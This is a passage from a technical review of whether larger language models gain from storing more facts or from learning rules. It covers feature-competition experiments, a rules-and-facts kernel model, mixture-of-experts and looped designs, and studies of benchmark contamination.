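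Using the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, a model with 10 billion parameters trained on 200 billion tokens reaches a loss of 2.13. A model with 1 billion parameters levels off at 2.17, however much text it trains on. A model with 3 billion parameters has a floor of 2.06, so it could match the 10-billion-parameter model after about 1.7 trillion tokens. A model needs more than roughly 1.5 billion parameters to reach 2.13 with any amount of text.

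Huang and colleagues rest the argument on a difference between two exponents. They put the exponent for model size at 0.46 with unlimited data, and at 0.34 when developers split a fixed computing budget between size and data in the best way. The formula itself gives both curves the same exponent. At the best split, the size and data terms stay in a fixed ratio, and the loss above L₀ is

$$\left(1+\frac{a}{b}\right)\frac{A}{N^{a}}.$$

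A smaller model with $N_s$ parameters therefore falls short for good if

$$\left(\frac{N}{N_s}\right)^{a}>1+\frac{a}{b}.$$

With Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected exponents, this is true of any model less than about a seventh the size of the larger one, so the numbers change but the argument still holds.

It still extrapolates to an unlimited amount of data, where the power law may not hold, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. Extrapolation is uncertain even over shorter distances. Mlodozeniec and Frei took four published sets of training runs and looked for curves that fitted each set at least as well as the standard method's curve. At 300 times the largest run's computing power, these curves' estimates of the computing power needed to reach a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146.

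The floor also doesn't show what the small model is missing, since a lookup table with limited space would have one too.

### Which features a narrow model keeps

To study what small models miss, Huang and colleagues built a mixture of 32 regression tasks. Each input is a list of 1,024 random numbers, and the correct answer to each task depends on certain weighted sums of them, called features. No two tasks share a feature. Within a task, features differ in strength, meaning how much of the answer depends on them, and about five features account for 90% of the total. Some tasks appear far more often than others, and in one version the rarest made up 0.25% of the training examples.

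The model compresses each input into N numbers, one per neuron, where N is the model's width. A separate decoder for each task computes the answer from those numbers. Every training step uses new random inputs, so the model can't succeed by reusing memorized examples, and any improvement with width has to come from learned structure.

Huang and colleagues prove that the best model of width N keeps the N features with the highest utility. The utility of feature j in task k is

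$$u_{k,j}=\pi_k\,\lambda_{k,j},$$

where π is the frequency of the task and λ the strength of the feature. The error that remains on a task is the total strength of its dropped features.

This example uses three invented tasks, which make up 60%, 30% and 10% of the data. Each task has three features, with strengths of 1, 1/4 and 1/9. The table gives each feature's utility.

| Feature | Common task (60%) | Middle task (30%) | Rare task (10%) |
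|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 |
| Second | 0.150 | 0.075 | 0.025 |
| Third | 0.067 | 0.033 | 0.011 |

A model with three neurons keeps the features with utilities of 0.600, 0.300 and 0.150, and learns nothing about the rare task. A fourth neuron adds the rare task's strongest feature, which removes 73% of the error on that task. Three neurons would be enough to learn the rare task perfectly if the model trained on nothing else, so the three-neuron model fails because of the other data it trains on.

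Changing the data can therefore have the same effect as enlarging the model. If the tasks' shares of the data were 50%, 30% and 20%, the rare task's strongest feature would have a utility of 0.200, ahead of the common task's second feature at 0.125, and three neurons would be enough to include it. Huang and colleagues suggest that making a task more frequent may teach it more efficiently than enlarging the model. The Decoder's *Researchers pinpoint why larger language models pick up skills* presents this as the main practical lesson.

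The trained models followed the ordering closely. In a simplified version with one feature per task, a model with N neurons learned the N most common tasks and almost nothing of the others. When Huang and colleagues made the rarer tasks more complex, frequency alone no longer predicted the order, but utility still did. Training for a million steps instead of 100,000 did not help the narrow models with the tasks they had missed. Their error on those tasks stayed close to that of always predicting the average answer.

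The ordering resembles Gu and colleagues' account of competition for space, which also applied to both facts and rules. We expect from both that rare facts and rare rules will appear only in larger models.

### Learning and forgetting

The ordering rule describes the best possible outcome for each width. Huang and colleagues also explain how training arrives there. Each step adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the current batch, and most batches consist largely of common tasks. A common task only changes the weights to the extent that the model still gets it wrong. In the regression mixture, the size of the common tasks' combined update is at most

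$$2\sqrt{u_{\max}\,\delta},$$

where $u_{\max}$ is the highest utility among their features and δ is the part of their signal, weighted by frequency, that the model has not yet captured. A wide model captures nearly all of it, so δ approaches zero and the updates fade. The remaining neurons are then free to learn rare tasks. In a narrow model, δ stays large and the common tasks keep reclaiming the same neurons.

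The smallest version of this has one neuron and two tasks. When the neuron has settled on the common task, an example of the rare task turns it slightly towards the rare one, and each later example of the common task turns it back. After G such examples, the share of the turn that remains is about

$$e^{-2\eta G},$$

where η is the size of a training step. If η is 0.01, about 82% remains after 10 common examples and 14% after 100. With a second neuron, each can specialize in one task, and the rare one is safe.

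If this account is right, the gap between examples should matter as well as their number. Huang and colleagues tested this by withholding a rare task for up to 1,280 steps and then supplying all the missed examples in a single batch, which kept the total number the same. Narrow models learned something from each batch but lost it before the next, while wide models retained enough for their knowledge of the task to accumulate.

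### Two tasks planted in OLMo

Huang and colleagues tested whether the same thing happens in language models by training five models with the open OLMo design on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text. They call the models 4M, 20M, 300M, 1B and 4B, but their full parameter counts range from 7 million to 4.7 billion.

The planted tasks use 100 randomly chosen tokens, each with a hidden value from 0 to 99. Each example consists of two of these tokens and an answer.

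- In the comparison task, the answer is one of two label tokens, which indicates whether the first value is smaller than the second. In "address analyze pony", the word "pony" means that it is.
- In modular addition, the answer is the token whose value is the sum of the other two, minus 100 if the sum is 100 or more.

Each task has 10,000 ordered pairs, half of which were in the training data. A model that had only memorized those pairs would have to guess on the rest, and would be right about half the time on comparisons and 1% of the time on additions.

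The frequency ranged from about 1,000 examples per batch to one every ten batches. Over 50,000 batches, each training pair appeared roughly 10,000 times at the highest frequency and once at the lowest.

Larger models learned both tasks at lower frequencies than smaller ones did. They had lower loss on the training pairs and higher accuracy on the held-out pairs, so they had learned the rule. For modular addition, only the larger models showed grokking, and only when the task was frequent enough. Performance improved with size in much the same way on the training and held-out pairs, so the trend on the training pairs alone would have been compatible with pure recall.

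A lack of total capacity can't explain why the small models failed. The answers to 5,000 addition pairs contain about 33,000 bits, and the smallest model could store about 14 million bits at Allen-Zhu and Li's rate of 2 bits per parameter. The rule takes even less space, since an ordering of 100 tokens contains about 525 bits and is most of what a model needs to know for either task.

The benefit of size also depended on frequency. With 10 to 100 comparison examples per batch, models of every size had about the same loss on the task once they had reached the same loss on ordinary text, but larger models got there sooner. With one example per batch, the smaller models' loss on the task levelled off, one model after another, while the larger models continued to improve. An evaluator who compared the models after equal amounts of training would see accuracy rise with size in both cases, and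 could not tell whether a smaller model was still improving slowly or had stopped.

We can't tell from these runs what unlimited training would do. Some of the levelling off may come from the learning rate, which falls during training. All five models also started at the same learning rate. Small models usually train best at higher rates than large ones, so better tuning might have narrowed the gap. Huang and colleagues note that they did not test larger models, much longer training or more extreme frequencies. They see their account as complementing explanations based on what a model can represent or how fast it learns.

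### Evidence from inside the models

Some of the evidence for a learned rule comes from the model's internal state rather than the trend across model sizes. In a model that had learned the comparison task, Huang and colleagues found a single direction in the internal state after the first layer that encoded the order of the 100 tokens. When they took the value along that direction from one example and inserted it into another, the answer changed to fit the inserted value in 96% of cases, which would not happen if the model had only memorized a list of pairs.

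For modular addition, larger models developed more Fourier modes, repeating wave patterns that represent numbers somewhat like positions on a clock face. Earlier work had found that small networks use such patterns after grokking the same task. Models that saw the task more often also developed more Fourier modes, and models with more of them were more accurate on held-out pairs.

Huang and colleagues then measured interference directly in runs where 100 comparison examples arrived together every 100 batches. For the neurons most involved in the task, they calculated the weight change that would most improve performance on it. They used cosine similarity to compare this with the change calculated from each batch. The similarity is 1 when the two changes point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated.

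In the 1B model, batches with planted examples had a similarity of about 0.08, and the ordinary text contributed almost nothing (0.00008, with a spread of 0.02). In the 20M model, the ordinary text alone had a similarity of 0.10, so its effect was as large as that of the planted examples in the 1B model. It also varied widely from batch to batch, with a spread of 0.09.

Huang and colleagues interpret this as interference. However, the figure of 0.10 is positive, so if it is a plain average, ordinary text pushed the small model slightly towards the task. The measurement is better evidence of noise than of overwriting. The evidence of forgetting is that the loss on the task got worse when Huang and colleagues supplied the same number of examples in larger groups that were further apart. Between groups, larger models also kept more of what they had gained.

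### Retaining examples on the way to a rule

A batch with a handful of examples doesn't contain enough information for a model to infer a rule. The model must instead keep something closer to a memory of those examples, which later ones can add to. Huang and colleagues therefore describe memorization as "a prerequisite to eventual generalization for rare tasks". On this view, larger models learn rare rules partly because they remember examples better.

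The regression mixture gives this idea only limited support. Huang and colleagues measured how well the neurons aligned with the task's features, so what a wide model kept between batches was already part of the rule. Modular addition gives better support, because grokking starts from memorized answers. A stricter test would follow individual pairs and check whether a model recalls them before it works out the rest.

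Xu and colleagues also found that larger models needed fewer exposures to recite a passage, which would be expected if they retained more from each exposure. Very frequent tasks may behave differently. Huang and colleagues suggest that too many exposures may move a model from a general solution back towards memorized answers, and Wang, Panda and colleagues found that overtrained models got worse at inferring missing links.

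If retaining examples leads a model to learn rules, better retention in the planted tasks would increase both recall and learned structure. This would contradict the assumption, in the argument from model size, that the two are competing explanations. A larger model that reproduces more of its training examples could also be closer to learning the rule, so signs of memorization would not be a reason to doubt that it had learned one.

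### Rules and facts in the same model

A model may also need both memorization and learned rules permanently. Most English verbs form the past tense by rule, but "went" has to be memorized. Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, study the simplest version of this situation that they can solve mathematically.

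Each training example is a list of random numbers with a label of +1 or −1. For most examples, a fixed rule determines the label: it is the sign of a weighted sum of the numbers. For a fraction ε of them, the label is random, and these are the facts. The model doesn't know which examples are which. Farné and colleagues then measure two errors:

- The generalization error is the share of new inputs on which the model departs from the rule.
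- The memorization error is the share of the random labels in the training data that the model gets wrong.

Guessing gives 50% on both. During training, the facts are indistinguishable from mistakes in the labels. Most research treats such mistakes as noise for the model to ignore, but here the model also has to reproduce the facts.

The simplest model, a linear classifier, can't both recover the rule exactly and store the facts. The facts have random labels, so a classifier that recovered the rule exactly would get half of them wrong. To store the facts, it has to distort the weights that represent the rule.

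Farné and colleagues give the model spare capacity by passing the inputs through many fixed random features and training only the final layer. As they added features, the model could reach lower values of both errors at once. Perfect recall became possible only with enough features. With unlimited features, the model becomes a form of kernel regression, which labels an input according to its similarity to each training example, as measured by a function called the kernel.

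### What the penalty and the kernel do

Regularization, a penalty on large weights, is one of two choices that determine how the spare capacity is divided. With almost no penalty, any nonlinear kernel stores every fact. A stronger penalty often improves the rule at first, because the model stops distorting it to fit random labels, but the model also stops storing some of those labels.

The other choice is the kernel itself. When the inputs are random and have many dimensions, only two numbers about the kernel matter. One, μ₁, measures its linear part, which learns the rule. The other, μ⋆, measures the nonlinear remainder, which stores the facts. When the model minimizes squared error, the best balance is

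$$\frac{\mu_1}{\mu_\star}=\left(\frac{\pi}{2(1-\varepsilon)^2}-1\right)^{-1/2}.$$

This balance is about 1.03 when 10% of the examples are facts and 0.44 when half are, so more facts require a larger nonlinear part. A kernel with exactly this balance stores every fact and learns the rule as well as any kernel in this class.

Farné and colleagues give detailed results for 10% facts and about 2.2 training examples per input dimension. The lowest generalization error any method could achieve is 0.2008. With squared error and the best penalty, the linear model and the two nonlinear kernels they plot, erf and ReLU, all reach 0.2084. The table adds the memorization errors that follow from their equations and the results with almost no penalty.

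| Model | Rule error, best penalty for the rule | Facts wrong | Rule error, almost no penalty | Facts wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 20.8% | 24% | 22.9% | 20% |
| Erf kernel | 20.8% | 17% | 22.1% | 0% |
| ReLU kernel | 20.8% | 1% | 21.2% | 0% |
| Best-balanced kernel | 20.8% | 0% | 20.8% | 0% |

With the best penalty, these models score about the same on a held-out test of the rule, although one has forgotten a quarter of the facts and another none. The three kernels also score about the same on a test of the facts when there is almost no penalty, even though they have learned the rule to different degrees.

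The hinge loss, another common training objective, brings the ReLU kernel closer to the optimum, with an error of 0.2031. But under the hinge loss, no kernel that stores every fact also reaches the lowest possible rule error. As the number of examples per dimension, α, increases, the optimal error falls as 1/α, while the error of kernel regression with squared error loss falls only as 1/√α. Numerical results suggest that the hinge loss also has this slower rate. Whether any network can match the faster rate and still store the facts is an open question.

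### Cats, dogs and cars

Farné and colleagues repeated the test with photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard image collection. The rule was to label cats +1 and dogs −1, and the facts were cars with random labels, which made up 20% of the training images. Kernel regression showed a trade-off similar to the one in the theory, though the details differed. Two kernels with the same μ₁ and μ⋆ no longer gave the same results, so those two numbers don't fully determine the results when the inputs have their own structure.

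They then compared networks that learn their own features, using 6,144 training images, 1,228 of them cars. After training each network, they froze everything except the final layer and refitted that layer with penalties of different strengths. With random, untrained features, the version that was best at telling cats from dogs got many of the cars' labels wrong. Training a two-layer network improved accuracy on both tasks, but some of the trade-off remained. In a four-layer network, the version that was best on cats and dogs also got every car's label right.

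The two trained networks each had about 2.7 million parameters, so both errors fell without any increase in size. Farné and colleagues do not claim that the extra layers alone caused this, since the designs also differed in other ways. The problem may also be easier with photographs than in the theory. A car looks nothing like a cat or a dog, so a network can learn to treat cars separately, but a random list of numbers has no feature that identifies it as a fact.

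### One score for two abilities

Most tests report a single score, which can rise because a model recalls more facts, applies rules better, or both. Suppose half the questions on a test depend on a rule and half on stored facts. A small model answers 70% of the rule questions and 50% of the factual ones correctly, for a total of 60%. A larger model scores 75%. It might answer every rule question correctly with no improvement on the factual ones, or answer 80% of the factual questions correctly with no improvement on the rule. The trend in total score across sizes is the same in both cases.

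Farné and colleagues can separate the two abilities because they recorded which labels were random, and Huang and colleagues can because they chose which pairs to leave out of training. People who write tests for commercial models rarely have either piece of information.

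## Mixture-of-experts and looped models, which separate storage from computation

A standard, or dense, language model uses almost all its weights to process each token. Each weight requires roughly one multiplication and one addition, so a model with ten times as many parameters does about ten times as much computation per token. A performance trend across dense models of different sizes can therefore reflect both greater storage for facts and more computation before answering. Recall should depend mainly on storage, while a task such as multi-step arithmetic may depend more on computation. Mixture-of-experts and looped models let researchers change one while holding the other fixed.

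### More storage for the same computation

A transformer layer has two main parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the single feed-forward network with several, called experts. A small component called the router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the k experts with the highest scores. For a token with internal state x, the output is

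$$y=\sum_{i\in S} g_i(x)\,\mathrm{FFN}_i(x),$$

where S is the set of chosen experts and the weights g, which sum to 1, come from the router's scores. Adding experts without changing k raises the total parameters but leaves the active parameters, and so the computation per token, almost unchanged. Raising k increases the active parameters and leaves the total alone.

If a model spreads its facts over all its experts, recall should depend on its total parameter count. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* supports this with its obscure-facts benchmark. Across 41 open mixture-of-experts models, accuracy correlated better with the logarithm of total parameters (R² of 0.67) than with that of active parameters (0.41). Accuracy rose 14.5 points with each tenfold increase in total parameters, close to the 15.1 points for dense models. But these models come from different developers and were trained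 on different data, and those with more total parameters often have more active ones too. A cleaner comparison requires training models specifically for it.

### Why extra experts might not help with reasoning

In *Mixture of Parrots*, Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024) made an early comparison of this kind and gave a mathematical reason to expect a split. In their example, the task is to determine whether a two-link path connects a source node to a destination node in a network. The proof is for a single-layer transformer.

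1. A two-link path exists exactly when the source's list of neighbours and the destination's list have a node in common.
2. Suppose two people hold one list each. To find out whether the lists overlap, they have to exchange a number of bits that grows in proportion to the number of possible nodes.
3. In the transformer, attention has to combine both lists into a limited set of numbers before any expert receives them. With width m and H attention heads there are mH such numbers, each with about log N bits for an input of length N.
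4. For |V| nodes, the model therefore needs

$$mH=\Omega\!\left(\frac{|V|}{\log N}\right),$$

which means that mH must grow at least as fast as the expression on the right.

The experts come after this bottleneck, so adding more of them cannot restore information that attention has already lost. A dense model of width |V| can solve the problem, but a model with 64 experts and the same total size is only about an eighth as wide and may be too narrow.

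Memorizing arbitrary labels is different because the router can split the examples among the experts. With n examples and K experts, each expert stores only about n/K labels. Jelassi and colleagues prove that, with a suitable number of experts, a model of width m needs roughly √(nm) active parameters, while a dense model needs roughly n. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, memorizing a million examples at width 100 would take on the order of 10,000 active parameters instead of a million. The total parameter count is about the same for both designs.

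Small trained models behaved as the theory predicts. When models memorized a phone book of invented names and numbers, the largest book they could learn with 90% accuracy depended on their total parameters, regardless of how many were active. Models were also tested on finding the shortest path between two nodes in new 50-node graphs. Accuracy on this task depended on the number of active parameters, and adding experts gave no consistent improvement.

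Jelassi and colleagues then trained models of up to 2.1 billion parameters on about 65 billion tokens of real text. Mixture-of-experts models roughly matched dense models with the same total number of parameters on questions about world knowledge, but did worse on commonsense and mathematics tests. At sizes above 159 million parameters, they also had a larger gap between their accuracy on mathematics problems from the training data and their accuracy on new ones. That gap is more direct evidence of memorization than the size trend, because it comes from comparing seen and unseen problems in the same model.

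A deeper model can pass information along in several steps, so the single-layer proof doesn't establish the same limit for it. The comparison at equal total size also doesn't show how much adding experts to a given model helps its reasoning, if at all.

### Trivia improves while mathematics peaks

Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, took up that question on a larger scale. They trained models of three widths, with 8 to 256 experts per layer, of which each token used 2 to 16. Every model in the main comparison trained on the same 125 billion tokens, about a quarter of them mathematics. They class TriviaQA (trivia questions) and HellaSwag (the test of choosing sensible endings) as memorization, and GSM8K (school-level word problems) and its variant GSM-Plus as reasoning.

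As the number of experts increased, the loss on ordinary text kept falling, and scores on TriviaQA and HellaSwag kept rising. GSM8K scores improved at first, then got worse past a certain total size. The loss on the correct answers also got worse, so all-or-nothing scoring doesn't explain the decline. Among models with the same training loss, those that used more experts per token did better at mathematics. A second set of models, trained mostly on Python code, peaked similarly on two programming tests.

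This resembles the decline that Wang, Panda and colleagues found on missing links. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that adding experts leaves each one with too little data. With 2 of 8 experts active, each expert processes about 31 billion of the 125 billion tokens on average, but with 2 of 256 active, it processes about 1 billion. That may be enough to store facts but too little to learn a procedure well.

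Tuning could also contribute to the decline. At equal training loss, lower learning rates and smaller initial weights improved mathematics scores and hardly affected the other two tests. Nakamura and colleagues say the decline persists when they control for such settings, but their sweep covered only models with 16 experts, so it can't show whether a better-tuned model with 256 experts would still fall behind.

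Nakamura and colleagues also tested whether reinforcement learning on GSM8K's training problems or extra computation at test time could reverse the decline. For the second method, each model answered every question 128 times and its most common answer counted. Both methods raised scores, but neither removed the peak in the main experiments. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that neither changes the trend, though their additional tests gave more mixed results. With more sampled answers, the decline shrank in models that used eight experts per token and grew in those that used two. When they removed GSM8K problems and imitations of them from the pretraining data, the peak remained, but reinforcement learning then changed the pattern somewhat, a result they left for later study.

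### Tokens per parameter

Nakamura and colleagues report that mathematics scores peaked at about 20 training tokens per total parameter, while TriviaQA and HellaSwag scores kept improving as that ratio fell. But every run used 125 billion tokens, so a peak at 20 tokens per parameter is also a peak at about 6 billion parameters, and the results don't show whether the ratio or the parameter count matters. Nakamura and colleagues expect that with more text the best design could have more experts, even for reasoning.

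They did train one model on a trillion tokens, eight times as many.

| Training tokens | TriviaQA | HellaSwag | GSM8K | GSM-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 billion | 27.9% | 42.6% | 31.8% | 18.8% |
| 1 trillion | 53.5% | 53.8% | 36.3% | 21.4% |

Trivia gained nearly six times as much as GSM8K, although mathematics should have gained the most if reasoning benefits mainly from more data and recall mainly from more parameters. The extra text was mostly general web pages, which exposed the model to more facts, more often, while the share of mathematics fell from about 26% to 7%. Tokens per parameter is therefore a poor summary without a description of what the tokens are about.

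Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025), in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, found a similar dependence in a different comparison. Under a fixed computing budget, a developer can train a large model on less text or a small model on more. Knowledge questions favoured larger models and programming tasks favoured more data, both on the benchmarks used to form the hypothesis and on all those held back to test it. The best model size for knowledge questions rose when they added knowledge-rich text and fell when they added code. The general exam MMLU was an exception. The shift fits a storage explanation, because a larger supply of facts needs more room, but it also means that the best number of parameters for a task depends on the training mixture.

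### More computation with the same storage

Looped models instead increase computation while keeping the number of parameters fixed, by passing each token through the same stack of layers several times. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* introduced the Ouro models, which have 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters and were trained with up to four passes. It also describes smaller experiments that measure the storage of knowledge separately from its use.

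To measure storage, the Ouro team trained models of 1 to 40 million parameters on invented biographies, with each person appearing 1,000 times. Models that ran their layers once and models that ran them four times both stored about 2 bits per parameter, so the extra computation did not let them store more facts.

To test how well models use knowledge, the team gave them nested arithmetic problems modulo 23. The models had to give the final result without writing down intermediate steps. The table gives accuracy on expressions with 24 operations, where guessing would score about 4%. In the last column, each model loops until a token has passed through a total of 12 layers.

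| Layers with their own weights | One pass | Looped to 12 layers of computation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.5% | 78.0% |
| 3 | 11.0% | 92.2% |
| 6 | 20.0% | 35.1% |
| 12 | 34.8% | 34.8% |

In the one-pass column, accuracy rises steadily as the model gains layers, like an ordinary size trend. When computation is equal, the two smallest models do far better than the largest. On this task, parameter count mattered because it brought more steps of computation rather than more storage. The training program kept generating new expressions, so a stored list of answers would have helped little.

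Sharing weights seems to help beyond adding steps, since the model with 12 separate layers had just as many steps. The Ouro team suggests that a looped model has to learn a repeated operation only once, while an ordinary one must relearn it in each layer. The comparison used a fixed training budget, so the 12-layer model might have caught up with more training. In a second test, on three-step questions about invented people, looped models also needed fewer distinct training questions than an ordinary model with the same six layers.

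On standard benchmarks, the two Ouro models roughly matched ordinary models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The ordinary models had different training data, so comparing one Ouro model across different numbers of passes is more useful. After one, two, three and four passes, the 1.4-billion-parameter model scored 41%, 60%, 67% and 67% on MMLU. MMLU partly tests knowledge, and the weights, which hold the facts, were the same each time. The gains were larger in subjects that need more reasoning. But the model was trained for four passes, so its score after one probably understates what a model built for a single pass could do.

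### HellaSwag in both categories

Nakamura and colleagues count HellaSwag as a memory test. Jelassi and colleagues place it among commonsense tasks, where mixture-of-experts models do worse than dense models with the same total number of parameters. Both results can be true, because adding experts may raise a model's HellaSwag score, as Nakamura and colleagues found, but the model may still do worse than a dense model that has as many parameters in total and uses all of them on every token.

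Other evidence makes it hard to treat HellaSwag as a test of recall. The smaller Ouro model's HellaSwag score rose from 55% after one pass to 74% after four, with no added storage. Xu and colleagues trained models in a way that kept them from reciting long passages, and HellaSwag scores still improved with model size. The questions ask for a plausible continuation of an everyday scene, so scores may depend on a model's general skill at predicting text. That would explain why Nakamura and colleagues found that they closely tracked the training loss.

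If HellaSwag doesn't count as a memory task, TriviaQA is the only one left in their comparison. TriviaQA is a reasonable test of recall, and the results on phone books and obscure facts agree with it. But steady improvement as experts are added would then not show that a task depends on memory, because HellaSwag improves in the same way.

### A lookup table that also improves reasoning

A lookup table is an even simpler form of storage than an expert. In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) added a table called Engram to models at the Chinese developer DeepSeek. At two layers, the model looks up the latest two or three tokens in the table and adds the matching entries to its internal state. A gate reduces their effect when they don't fit the context. The model reads only a few entries per token, so a larger table requires almost no extra computation.

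If storage helped only recall, a larger table should raise scores on factual questions but not on reasoning questions. Cheng and colleagues trained four models, each with 3.8 billion active parameters, on the same 262 billion tokens. The first Engram model has 55 routed experts per layer instead of 72, to make room for a table of 5.7 billion parameters. The second has a table of 18.5 billion parameters.

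| Test | Dense, 4.1 billion total | Mixture-of-experts, 26.7 billion | With Engram, 26.7 billion | Larger Engram, 39.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 33.0% | 48.8% | 50.7% | 51.8% |
| PopQA (facts about entities) | 15.1% | 19.2% | 19.4% | 21.2% |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 42.8% | 50.9% | 55.9% | 57.5% |
| GSM8K (word problems) | 35.5% | 58.4% | 60.6% | 62.6% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 26.8% | 37.8% | 40.8% | 38.4% |

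Replacing experts with a lookup table raised the BBH score by 5 points and the trivia score by only 1.9. Enlarging the table then improved scores on most tests, including GSM8K, but lowered them by 2 points or more on both programming tests. Cheng and colleagues attribute such losses to too little training. The HumanEval drop amounts to only about four of its 164 problems, so it could also be noise.

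The first two columns are a bigger problem for a clean split. At equal computation per token, the extra experts added 15.8 points on TriviaQA and 22.9 on GSM8K. The mathematics score rose as tokens per parameter fell from 64 to 10, and rose again when the larger table brought the ratio below 7. These results don't show the peak that Nakamura and colleagues reported at 20 tokens per parameter, but comparing two models on either side of a peak could easily miss it, and table entries may not act like experts.

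Cheng and colleagues propose that the table frees early layers for other work. An ordinary model uses several of these layers to assemble a name such as "Diana, Princess of Wales" from its separate tokens, which the table can supply directly. In support of this, they found that the internal state after layer 5 of the Engram model was most similar to the state after about layer 12 of the mixture-of-experts model. In effect, more storage gave the model more usable computation, so storage and computation are hard to separate even when the amount of arithmetic is equal.

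Switching the table off separated factual recall from reading comprehension more sharply. The trained model kept only 29% of its TriviaQA score, but 81% to 93% of its scores on reading comprehension, where the passage contains the answer. The model had never trained without the table, so part of the loss may come from the sudden change. Some of the trivia loss could also come from trouble recognizing names in the questions rather than from losing the facts. Cheng and colleagues consider the results for mixed tasks such as mathematics too noisy to interpret.

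Loss can also follow a smooth scaling curve when only storage grows, with no increase in computation per token. When Cheng and colleagues attached tables of increasing size to a fixed model, adding up to 13 billion parameters, the loss on new text fell as a power law.

### Larger models

The finding about recall has some support near the largest sizes, because Li's 41 mixture-of-experts models include one with 1.6 trillion parameters, but the finding about mathematics rests on much smaller experiments. Training a model with 1.6 trillion parameters at 20 tokens per parameter would take 32 trillion tokens, about 250 times as many as Nakamura and colleagues used. They also note that flagship models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 already use mixture-of-experts designs. Such models can do mathematics well, so any penalty for extra experts must depend on the amount and kind of training.

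### Combining the two comparisons

A better size test would train two series of models on the same data. The first would increase total parameters while keeping computation per token fixed, and the second would increase computation while keeping the number of parameters fixed. Recall of isolated facts should improve across the first series but barely change across the second. Performance on tasks that require many steps should improve substantially across the second.

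The second series gives the better evidence. Looping left storage at about 2 bits per parameter, so greater capacity for facts is unlikely to explain a score that rises with the number of passes. Extra passes might still help a model retrieve or combine facts it already has. A benefit from computation also doesn't prove that the model learned a general rule, so the test still needs held-out questions.

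A rise in the first series is harder to interpret, because scores on GSM8K and BBH rose too. Extra storage can free layers for other work, and many reasoning questions also require facts. Huang and colleagues' account of rare rules suggests that total parameters could help a model learn rules as well as store facts, if extra experts keep common tasks from taking over the neurons that rare tasks need. A flat or falling curve in this series would be more informative than a rising one, if the scores have room to rise and the developer has tuned each model separately.

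Both series require new training runs, which an outside evaluator of a commercial model usually can't do. Comparing released models is a weak substitute because they differ in data and training as well as design, and many developers publish neither the total nor the active parameter count.

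## Benchmark questions that may have leaked into training data

An outside evaluator who can't train new models can still choose the questions, and usually chooses a public benchmark. Many of these benchmarks have been online for years, along with their answers, so the training data may contain test questions or answers. This is called contamination. Larger models recite more passages after the same number of exposures, so they can also answer more leaked questions from memory, and benchmark scores then rise with model size.

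A second curve helps separate the explanations. It shows the same models' scores on questions they can't have seen, such as new ones or copies of the originals with different numbers. The table gives invented scores, in percent, for three models of increasing size.

| Questions | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40 | 60 | 80 |
| Altered, first case | 38 | 57 | 76 |
| Altered, second case | 38 | 42 | 45 |

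In the first case, every model keeps 95% of its original score, so almost all of the improvement carries over to unseen questions. The gap still grows from 2 points to 4, because 5% of a higher score is more points. In the second case, the score on the original questions rises by 40 points, but the score on the altered questions rises by only 7. Recall of leaked answers would explain this, but so would alterations that made only the harder questions, which only the larger models could answer, more difficult.

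### Leaks planted on purpose

Researchers who add benchmark questions to the training data themselves can make sure that the leaked and unseen questions are about equally hard. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) pooled questions from seven benchmarks, including MMLU and HellaSwag, and divided them into groups with the same mix. They kept one group of 10,000 questions out of the training data and inserted the others between 4 and 144 times. They also removed near-duplicates, because all seven benchmarks contained questions that repeated others or gave away their answers.

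When all models were trained on 7 billion tokens, including the leaked questions four times in the training data raised accuracy on them by 5 percentage points in a model with 124 million parameters and by 20 points in one with 1.6 billion. The next table shows results from a second series of models, each trained on about 20 tokens per parameter.

| Parameters | Held out | 4 exposures | 12 exposures | 144 exposures |
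|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 96.5% |
| 350 million | 44.7% | 55.7% | 69.9% | 95.5% |
| 774 million | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 96.1% |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 95.4% |

From the smallest model to the largest, accuracy rose by 10 points on held-out questions and by 19 points on questions seen four times in training, so about half of the 19-point rise came from the leak. When questions were seen 144 times, even the smallest model answered nearly all of them correctly, and accuracy no longer rose with model size. The gap between leaked and held-out questions then shrank from 54 points in the smallest model to 43 in the largest. A narrowing gap is therefore not evidence that a benchmark is clean if scores on its original questions are near the maximum.

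Further training on clean text weakens the effect. With 300 tokens per parameter, 12 exposures no longer made a detectable difference to the smallest model. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) repeated the experiment on a model with 1.5 billion parameters and about 140 tokens per parameter. Four exposures added about 1 point, and 144 exposures added 19. For the largest model in the table, the same numbers of exposures added 16 and 43 points.

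Larger models seem to need more new text before they forget leaked benchmark questions. Bordt and colleagues inserted benchmark questions partway through the training of two OLMo models, one with 5.9 times as many parameters as the other. The larger model needed about 5.9 times as many further tokens to lose the same share of its advantage on those questions. In a family like Pythia, where every model trains on the same text, the effect of a leak should therefore last longer in the larger models and make scores rise more steeply with size.

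### New and altered questions

Once a whole benchmark has leaked, no part of it can serve as a held-out test, so researchers write new questions or change the old ones. In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues wrote GSM1k, a new set of problems in the style of GSM8K, and found signs that some models had overfitted to the older test. The same year, Chulin Xie and colleagues fine-tuned models on computer-generated logic puzzles. The models could memorize the training puzzles perfectly and fail on slight variations, yet they also got better at solving such puzzles in general. A model that does worse on altered questions may therefore still have learned some structure.

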